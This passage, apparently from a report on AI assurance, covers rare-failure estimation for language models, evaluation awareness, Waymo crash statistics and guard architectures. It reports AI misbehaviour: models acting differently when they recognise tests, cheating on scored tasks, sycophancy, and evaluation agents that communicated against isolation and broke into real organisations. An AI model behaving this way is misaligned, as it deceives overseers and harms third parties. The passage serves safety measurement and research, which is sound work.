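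Sampling only a few answers per prompt does not reveal which prompts fail only occasionally. A companion paper by Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three answers. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers. The paper covers the same four models as the first, so it does not independently confirm the first paper's results.

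The failure rates also depend heavily on what Broadwater counts as a failure. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the answers into several categories, which allow three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% | about 4 |
| Also answers that do not clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | about 11 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | about 2.5 |

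From the last row, Broadwater calculates about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. Broadwater says that the estimates hold only for the operational profile tested, so these totals apply only to a service whose users send nothing but this kind of request, spread evenly over the 18 categories.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Most researchers can sample only about ten thousand answers per prompt. To estimate the rates of rarer failures, they need an assumption in place of the missing data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the risks of the worst prompts grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases.

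In one method, researchers start with a few hundred prompts of one type, such as attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and estimate the probability p that each one produces the harmful answer. This gives more information than a pass or a fail, because two prompts that both pass may have probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹². They then use these estimates to predict the highest p in a much larger set of prompts.

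The prediction uses only the ten highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each one to −ln(−ln p), plot it against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts with at least that probability, and fit a straight line. The line implies that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, so the method multiplies it by three quarters for each further tenfold increase. It predicts 10^(−4.5), or about 3 in 100,000, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 4 in 10,000 for the worst of 100,000.

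The straight line follows if the highest risks have a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard forms that the extremes of large samples tend towards. Statistical theory makes this plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the ten riskiest prompts out of a few hundred are far enough into the tail for the line to hold.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, with 19 dangerous substances and 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. But a smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts.

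The result covers prompts that another model wrote. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but prompts from real users and attackers may follow a different one. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries but have not checked this.

### Sampling from an altered model

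Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and alter the model. They make an unsafe version by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, sample answers from that version, and then correct for the alteration. The method requires a judge and access to the model's weights.

The correction gives each harmful answer a weight of p/q, where p is the original model's probability of writing exactly that answer and q is the unsafe version's. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers estimates the original model's failure probability. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 10⁻⁴ in the original model and 0.2 in the unsafe version, and p/q is the same for every harmful answer. About 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing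 by 500 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴. If the researchers had drawn the 500 answers from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

The estimate relies on the unsafe version producing every important kind of failure that the original produces, often enough for some of each kind to appear in the sample. If the unsafe version almost never gives the original's most common kind of harmful answer, most samples will miss it and the estimate will be far too low. Occasionally a sample will include such an answer, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

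Reichherzer and colleagues saw both errors when they tried importance sampling on coding tasks. In one task, the altered model's sample contained none of the faulty programs that the original model had written, and two estimates came out more than 60 times too low. In another, a single rare failure made one estimate 11 times too high. The researchers could recognize these errors only because they had also counted the original model's failures directly, which would not be possible for a truly rare failure.

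The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling only from the original model. It uses signals inside the model to find half-written answers that seem more likely to end in a failure, and periodically shifts the computing budget towards them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method that splits a rare event into stages and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, six successive stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of 10⁻⁶, and each stage is common enough to measure.

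An importance-sampling estimate covers one prompt, and rewording the prompt can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. The lower figure is unconfirmed, because the researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, too few to verify probabilities much below one in 10,000.

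They also used the estimates for 30% of the reworded prompts to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But they split the prompts at random, so both groups would usually have contained rewordings of the same request. Entirely new requests would be a harder test.

### A guaranteed lower bound

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on the probability of harm without any statistical assumption. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A program can therefore treat the possible answers to a prompt as a branching tree, follow the branches that look most harmful, and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful answers the program missed would only add to it. The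 bound holds even if the search is poor, as long as the judge identifies harmful answers correctly and an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever comes next.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the best ways to rob a bank. At one setting, a search showed that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 10%. The true probability could be anywhere between these two limits, which differ by a factor of about 75,000.

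Nazeri and colleagues present their work as a step towards certifying language models, but a lower bound on harm can only prove that a model is unsafe. A safety claim needs an upper limit, and they still get theirs by counting samples. In most of their experiments, the judge was a short list of forbidden words, so an answer counted as harmful if it used one of them in any context. Their bound, like the estimates from importance sampling, covers one prompt at a time.

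### Amplifying a failure and extrapolating back

Reichherzer and colleagues developed a method for measuring failures that safety training has made rare. The method requires the model's token probabilities from before and after the training. The researchers compare the two to see how the training changed the probability of each token, then reverse this change and exaggerate the reversal until the failure is common enough to count.

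For each possible next token u, they set

ln p_α(u) = ln p_before(u) + α[ln p_before(u) − ln p_after(u)] − c

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and setting it to 0 gives the untrained one. Positive values give models that fail more often than either.

In the main example, the model Qwen3-8B has to write a program that compares two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) were failures. The token probabilities in those 124 answers can also be used to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. If this slope, s, stays constant down to α = −1, the trained model's failure probability is 0.12 × e^(−5.5s).

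Over such a distance, a small error in the slope changes the answer greatly. A hypothetical slope of 1.6 would give 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, but if the true slope were 10% steeper, the answer would be 0.8 × 10⁻⁵, less than half as much.

In place of the missing data, the method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line between the point of measurement and the trained model. Reichherzer and colleagues describe this as an empirical pattern that their equations do not guarantee. They compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, the lowest of which were a few in 100,000. In 37 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. One of the other four estimates was about eight times too low, which made the model look safer than it was, and another was five times too high.

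Only the 1,024 answers at the chosen value of α need marking. The researchers also generate a few thousand answers to choose that value, but these don't need marking. Direct sampling at a rate of 10⁻⁵ can require several hundred thousand marked answers. The evidence so far comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, where a program could decide whether an answer had failed.

Each of these comparisons required a direct count, so nobody has confirmed that the straight line holds at rates of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹, where a developer with a billion users would most want to use it. Butler and Finelli saw the same difficulty in testing whether versions of a program fail independently.

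### From one prompt to real use

To estimate the probability of failure in real use, a tester has to average the risks of single prompts over the prompts that people actually send. Suppose that one real prompt in a million has a 10% chance of a harmful answer and that all the others are safe. The failure probability in use is then 10⁻⁷. A tester could measure the risk of 10,000 other prompts exactly and get zero every time. The tester would have to draw about three million prompts from real use to have a 95% chance of including even one dangerous prompt.

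Importance sampling and amplification therefore reduce the number of answers needed for each prompt, but not the number of prompts. The extrapolation by Jones and colleagues extends beyond the prompts in the test, if the dangerous ones lie on the same line as the rest. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users to generate realistic prompts. Such a model would be a simulator, and testers would need reason to believe that it doesn't leave out the prompts that matter. None of these studies estimates a failure probability for real use.

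### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company had installed software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result each time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

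Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, since test questions often look artificial. Evaluation awareness means that a model identifies its situation as a test, correctly or not.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction d of n tests and never fails in those. Only the other (1 − d)n tests can reveal a failure, so if no test fails, the limit they support rises from 3/n to 3/[(1 − d)n]. If d is 20%, only 2,400 of 3,000 tests can reveal a failure, and the limit is 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. If d is 99%, only 30 can, and the limit is 10%.

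This may overstate the evidence from testing, because it treats the recognised tests as a random selection. A model might recognise every test of the most dangerous kind, perhaps because those are the hardest to make realistic. The remaining tests would then give no evidence about that danger, however many there were.

But a model may also mistake some real requests for tests and behave well on those. If it does so for a fraction f of real requests, the limit becomes (1 − f)/(1 − d) × 3/n. When f equals d, this is 3/n again. The estimate is therefore distorted only when the model can distinguish tests from real use. A model that treated every request as a test would not distort it, at least until it stopped doing so.

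Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

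Other researchers count how often a model shows verbalised awareness, meaning that it writes, in the reasoning before its answer, that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In the same month, Anthropic reported a rate of about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its automated tests. In February 2026, according to Anthropic, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

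If d were 20.6%, a tester could make up for it by running 26% more tests, but the verbalised rate may be higher or lower than d. A model may recognise a test without writing so, in which case the true d is higher. It may also write that it suspects a test and then behave as it would have anyway, in which case the test keeps its full value. If the verbalised rate falls from one version of a model to the next, the newer version may recognise fewer tests or may just mention them less often. To estimate the effect on behaviour, testers have to compare how often the model fails when it believes it is being tested with how often it fails when it does not.

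Drawing more answers from each prompt doesn't help much, because whether a model recognises a test depends largely on the prompt. If it does, even 10,000 answers or a perfect importance-sampling estimate will describe only its behaviour in recognised tests. Extrapolation across prompts has the same problem if the test prompts look more artificial than real ones. The lower bound of Nazeri and colleagues is less affected, since a harmful answer to a prompt remains possible whether or not the model recognised the test. Low estimates are in doubt, because a low rate of harmful answers may come from a safe model or from a recognised test.

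### How to score cheating

A test result can depend on how testers score a model's behaviour, even when they agree on what the model did. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

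Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It cheats in 30 of them, and of the other 70 it succeeds in 40 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

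More attempts would narrow the statistical uncertainty around each of the three figures but would not reduce the differences between them. How to count cheating depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much useful work the model will do should count it as failure, while someone worried about what the model could do if it stopped cheating might discard those attempts. For an assurance case, the 30 cheating attempts may matter most as failures in their own right, and time horizons do not measure that 30% failure rate.

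## What operating experience has added

Driverless cars have the best public records of operation of any machine-learned system whose failures can kill. Their operators in the United States must report crashes to the federal government, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive, without which a crash count means little. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 crashes involving Waymo cars in six months of federal records, but that count doesn't show how severe the crashes were. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

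For operators that publish no mileage, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. The share of crashes that involve a single vehicle is about a fifth to a half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. But a fleet with a smaller share of these crashes could still have more of them per mile than human drivers if it crashed often enough in other ways, so mileage is needed to compare the rates.

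### Waymo against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes on surface streets with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
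|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% |

If the human figures are exact, chance variation in Waymo's counts gives a 95% interval of 85% to 99% for the first reduction and 79% to 85% for the second. The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 88 front-to-rear collisions, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only about half.

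The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. For injury crashes, Waymo also adds an estimate for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

The newest peer-reviewed version of this comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees. It covers 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types, with the largest reduction at intersections. The totals for later mileage use the same methods but have not been peer reviewed.

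Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a paper submitted to a journal. They read the federal reports on 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

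The intervals for single crash types are much wider. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but this figure is based on two crashes, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.02 to 0.37. The ratio for collisions with cyclists was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with a rate much lower or much higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's newer figures point clearly to an improvement, with 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected.

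### How good is the benchmark?

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.49. In San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas and did not weight them towards the busiest streets.

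Someone who distrusts Waymo's adjustments can compare its published injury rate, 0.67 per million miles, with the lower human figure. This comparison is biased against Waymo because it counts the company's injury crashes broadly and everyone else's narrowly. The reduction then shrinks from 82% to a still substantial 55%.

Another complication is that about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injury. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in harm, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries. But empty miles do matter when estimating the risk per trip. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides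 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Counted per mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction would become roughly 65%.

Some critics say the comparison mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking, because it sets new cars full of sensors against an average fleet with many old cars. Waymo answers with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re conducted with the company. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for vehicles built from 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference, though the evidence again comes partly from Waymo. Koopman objects that aggregate safety figures can be used for public relations and to play down unusual failures. Teoh and colleagues point out that the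 human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a fleet can beat it and still be unsafe.

The figures also combine every version of the software since driverless service began. Waymo explains that dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past effect on road safety, but the result does not measure the safety of any single version. The figures also do not cover freeways or serious snow.

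### Deaths

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths, and the data do not yet support one. Even if the fleet had driven its 271.3 million miles without a death, the rule of three would only show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles. That limit is almost exactly the national rate for human drivers, so the fleet has only now reached the distance at which a record of no deaths would match the target in the RAND study.

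In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was killed by another car whose driver fled. Neither death suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but statistics for human drivers include such deaths, so a fair comparison must count them. Counting both crashes raises the limit to 2.3 per 100 million miles.

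The national rate isn't quite the right comparison, because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, one would expect six fatal crashes in Waymo's mileage. If Waymo has had only two, the chance of two or fewer at the human rate is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If it has had only one, the chance of one or none is 2%. The conclusion therefore depends on a single crash, and on how well the human rate represents driving on the streets where Waymo operates.

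### Why a good record may hide many faults

Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) explains why a low failure rate may be hard to reduce further. Suppose one system has 100 faults, each causing a failure once in 10⁸ demands, and another has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 10¹¹ demands. Both systems fail once in a million demands, so after 10⁹ demands without repairs both would have failed about a thousand times.

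| After 10⁹ demands | 100 faults | 100,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults seen | 99.995% | about 1% |
| Failure probability if every fault seen is repaired | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Repairing the faults that have already caused failures can make the first system more than 20,000 times safer, while a thousand such repairs to the second would reduce its probability of failure by only 1%. The overall failure rate doesn't show this difference, but the list of failures does. In the first system, each fault has caused about ten failures, while in the second, almost every failure comes from a new fault.

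The statistician I. J. Good published a way to use this in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next demand reveals a new fault is about the number of faults seen exactly once, divided by the number of demands. In the second system that is 990/10⁹, or nearly one in a million, so almost all of the risk lies in faults nobody has seen. The method requires deciding which failures have the same cause. For a neural network, where a defect may be spread across thousands of weights, that decision is partly a matter of judgment.

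On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here it was dangerous because she was under the car.

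Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and estimated in the recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by then, so its chance of having had such a collision was between 5% and 39%, and its record before the accident could not have ruled the fault out. If Waymo's cars had the same fault, its present mileage would include between 3 and 27 such collisions, so a larger fleet can uncover faults of this kind. The same fleet would need a thousand times longer to uncover faults that are a thousand times rarer.

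### Finding faults and repairing them

An operator can repair a fault in every car at once, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake doesn't make other drivers better. In *Does Software Have to Be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (2013), Peter Bishop used the effect of fleet-wide repairs to put a limit on the number of accidents that software can cause over a fleet's life.

If a program has N faults, and its operator repairs each one throughout the fleet as soon as it causes a failure, there can be at most N failures, however large the fleet grows. In practice, engineers may not find the cause the first time. If each failure has a probability d of leading to a successful repair, each fault causes at most 1/d failures on average. If a fraction a of failures lead to accidents, the expected number of accidents is then at most Na/d. For example, with 10 faults, a one in two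 chance of a successful repair and a one in 100 chance of an accident, the fleet would have at most 0.2 expected accidents over its life. Delays in repair increase this number, because other cars in the fleet keep driving with the fault until the repair reaches them.

Bishop and Bloomfield derived a related limit in 1996. A fault that causes a failure with probability λ per demand is still undiscovered after T demands with probability e^(−λT), so it adds λe^(−λT) to the expected failure probability on the next demand. This is largest when λ is 1/T, because a fault with a higher λ would probably have been found already and one with a lower λ is less likely to cause a failure. The maximum is 1/(eT), so N faults add at most N/(eT), or about 0.37N/T. With 100 faults and 10⁹ demands, the failure probability is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ on average. That is about 12 times higher than the limit from the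 rule of three after 10⁹ demands without a failure, but it applies even if the system has failed and engineers have repaired it along the way. With 100,000 faults, the limit rises to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high to be useful.

Both results require that the number of faults has a limit and that repairs introduce no new ones. An experienced team may be able to justify such a limit for conventional code. Nobody has a good way to count the faults in a neural network, and retraining it to remove one may create others.

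Aviation has long learned from failures that don't cause accidents. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but not those of other companies. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report such incidents confidentially to NASA, which doesn't license or punish them, and one report can lead to a correction for every airline.

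### Measuring trouble before the accident

Operators can also watch for events that happen much more often than accidents. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false and the company has to investigate.

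Suppose a safety case claims that, at most once every 20,000 miles, a car has to brake hard for a pedestrian it detected late. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week should then average no more than 200 such events a week. The company might set an alert threshold of 235, which a fleet exactly at the claimed rate would exceed by chance in fewer than one week in 100. If an update made late braking 50% more common, the fleet would almost certainly exceed the threshold in the first week. At the human fatality rate, the same fleet would have about one death every five months, so a 50% rise in deaths could take years to detect.

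The company still needs evidence that late braking is connected with deaths. Counting instances of late braking also would not have revealed Cruise's mistake about what to do after a collision, though counting misclassified collisions might have.

Operators can act without waiting for a crash. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones, although federal data showed no Waymo incident of that kind in Phoenix.

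American rules rely mainly on crash reports. Under a standing order from the road safety agency NHTSA, companies must report certain crashes if automation was engaged within the preceding 30 seconds. In June 2025 the agency raised the damage threshold, bringing it closer to the one for police reports. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, so the government cannot calculate a crash rate for a company that withholds its mileage. Teoh and colleagues want monthly mileage by location, divided into driverless and supervised driving. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale" but considers the present data too poor to monitor a large expansion.

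EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, under a scheme due to take full effect in 2027.

### An update that passed its tests

Language models have no operating record comparable to the mileage record for vehicles. The best-documented case of a failed prediction is the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

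Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and gave the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The release checks included no evaluation for flattery, and OpenAI decided to launch because the evaluations and user trial had gone well. It later called this the wrong decision. The company thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery by weakening another signal that had limited it.

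This failure was common enough that a few hundred conversations would have revealed it to someone looking for it. The user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A trial a hundred times larger would have given OpenAI more confidence in the same mistaken conclusion. The expert testers' comments were few, but they were better evidence because they concerned the behaviour that had gone wrong.

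OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The operational profile had therefore shifted towards conversations in which flattery does the most harm. Use exposed the problem within days because so many people encountered it. A dangerous answer to one medical question in a million would have taken longer to notice.

### Agents that left the test

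In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged this in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated separately and reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation was scored.

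In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In each case, people had relied on a test environment to keep failures harmless, but the environment could itself fail. Earlier evaluations without a breach gave limited evidence about later ones, because more capable agents were trying more ways out. The public record was also incomplete, so anyone relying on it in June would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic's evaluations since April had been free of such incidents.

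The number of agents involved does not give a useful failure rate either, because the agents were communicating and one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others. Treating the 1,200 agents as independent trials would give a failure rate of 58%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 61%. For predicting the next evaluation, the incident may be closer to a single failure than to 700.

### Turning incidents into rates

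Nobody can tell from Anthropic's four incidents how likely the next evaluation is to cause a breach. Four in 10,000 comparable evaluations would be a rate of one in 2,500, while four in 10 million would be one in 2.5 million. For others to calculate the rate, the company would have to publish how many evaluations it ran, for how long, with which models, and how many gave agents a possible route to the internet. It would also have to say which evaluations it searched for breaches, since one that nobody examined cannot be counted as breach-free.

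For chatbots, the equivalent of mileage is the number of requests, broken down by model version and type of use. A developer also needs to know what share of failures it detects. Suppose users report 20 dangerous answers in a billion conversations about health. If they notice and report one dangerous answer in 100, there were about 2,000, or two per million conversations. Road safety researchers can make this correction for injury crashes because insurance records and telephone surveys have shown how many go unreported.

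A developer could avoid that correction by drawing conversations at random and having doctors judge them. If 300,000 conversations contained no dangerous answer, the rule of three would support an upper limit of one dangerous conversation in 100,000, for that version of the model and the questions people were asking at the time.

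## The dependability view and its guarded architectures

Sampling can support a claim that at most one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, but the strictest safety targets are thousands of times lower. The dependability view is a proposal for reaching those targets even when a system contains a learned component that nobody fully understands.

### The argument

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for this view at length, and their case comes down to four steps:

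1. Tests and past operation alone cannot support a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.
2. The missing confidence has to come from a thorough understanding of how the system works, which gives engineers reason to believe that it has few faults or none.
3. Nobody understands large learned components this well.
4. Strong assurance therefore cannot rest on a learned component, and a system that contains one must get its assurance from its other parts.

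The arithmetic of failure-free testing supports the first step. The second step is slightly too strong, because a long record of similar products that all proved fault-free could also justify prior confidence. However, no developer of large neural networks has such a record. The third step describes the present state of knowledge, which research could change. Bloomfield and Rushby mention progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to concepts, but they judge it still some way from what assurance requires.

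The conclusion applies only to strong claims. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some uses of AI need only modest confidence, which valid statistical testing might supply. The argument also does not show that the other parts of a system can keep it safe. That has to be shown for each system, and most objections to the dependability view concern cases where showing it seems difficult.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe their aim as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They consider aligning opaque models (training them to behave as people intend) intractable. They want governments to require external monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk applications.

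### Avoiding faults, tolerating them and recovering

Dependability engineers have three broad strategies. Fault avoidance means building a system so carefully that it contains no faults, and it is the main strategy for aircraft software. Fault tolerance means catching an error before it causes a failure. Resilience concerns what happens after a failure. For example, a failed train may stop and go out of service for repair, and after a crash the railway may revise its signalling.

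Bloomfield and Rushby rule out fault avoidance as the main strategy for learned components because it requires an understanding of those components that nobody has. They rely mostly on fault tolerance, which needs a clear statement of what counts as an error. They recommend resilience where people can accept some failures and learn from them, but not where a single failure would do irreversible harm.

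Engineers have dealt with opaque components before, because companies that build critical systems often buy software without learning how its supplier wrote it. Engineers call such software "commercial off-the-shelf" software or "software of uncertain pedigree". Suppose a chemical plant buys such a program to control a heater. Its engineers can add a separate thermostat that cuts the power at 90°C, and the safety case can then depend on the thermostat.

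Bloomfield and Rushby describe their approach to AI as very similar to the methods developed for bought-in software. But a cheap instrument can measure the heater's one dangerous quantity, whereas no instrument measures whether a shape at the roadside is a child about to run into the street.

### A guard, step by step

The dependability view works best for a system like the unmanned aircraft in Bloomfield and Rushby's report. That aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a set portion of airspace, called a geofence. Suppose a neural network flies a drone over a quarry, using a camera to decide where to go. A guard keeps the drone inside the quarry's geofence in five steps.

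1. **Sense.** A satellite receiver and motion sensors, which do not depend on the network, report the drone's position and velocity many times a second.
2. **Build a model.** The guard's picture of the world consists of the drone's position and velocity, a stored map of the boundary, and equations for how the drone slows down.
3. **Check a condition.** At 20 metres per second, the drone travels 10 metres if the guard takes half a second to react, and another 50 while braking at 4 metres per second squared. Allowing 5 metres for error in the position, the guard requires at least 65 metres between the drone and the boundary ahead.
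4. **Intervene.** If the distance falls below 65 metres, the guard disconnects the network from the motors and sends its own commands.
5. **Reach a safe state.** The drone stops, hovers and lands inside the quarry.

Engineers can verify each step without knowing why the network flew towards the boundary. They must also decide what the guard should do if the satellite signal disappears, perhaps land the drone at once. They must keep the guard's memory, power and computing time separate from the network's, so that a fault in the network cannot disable the guard.

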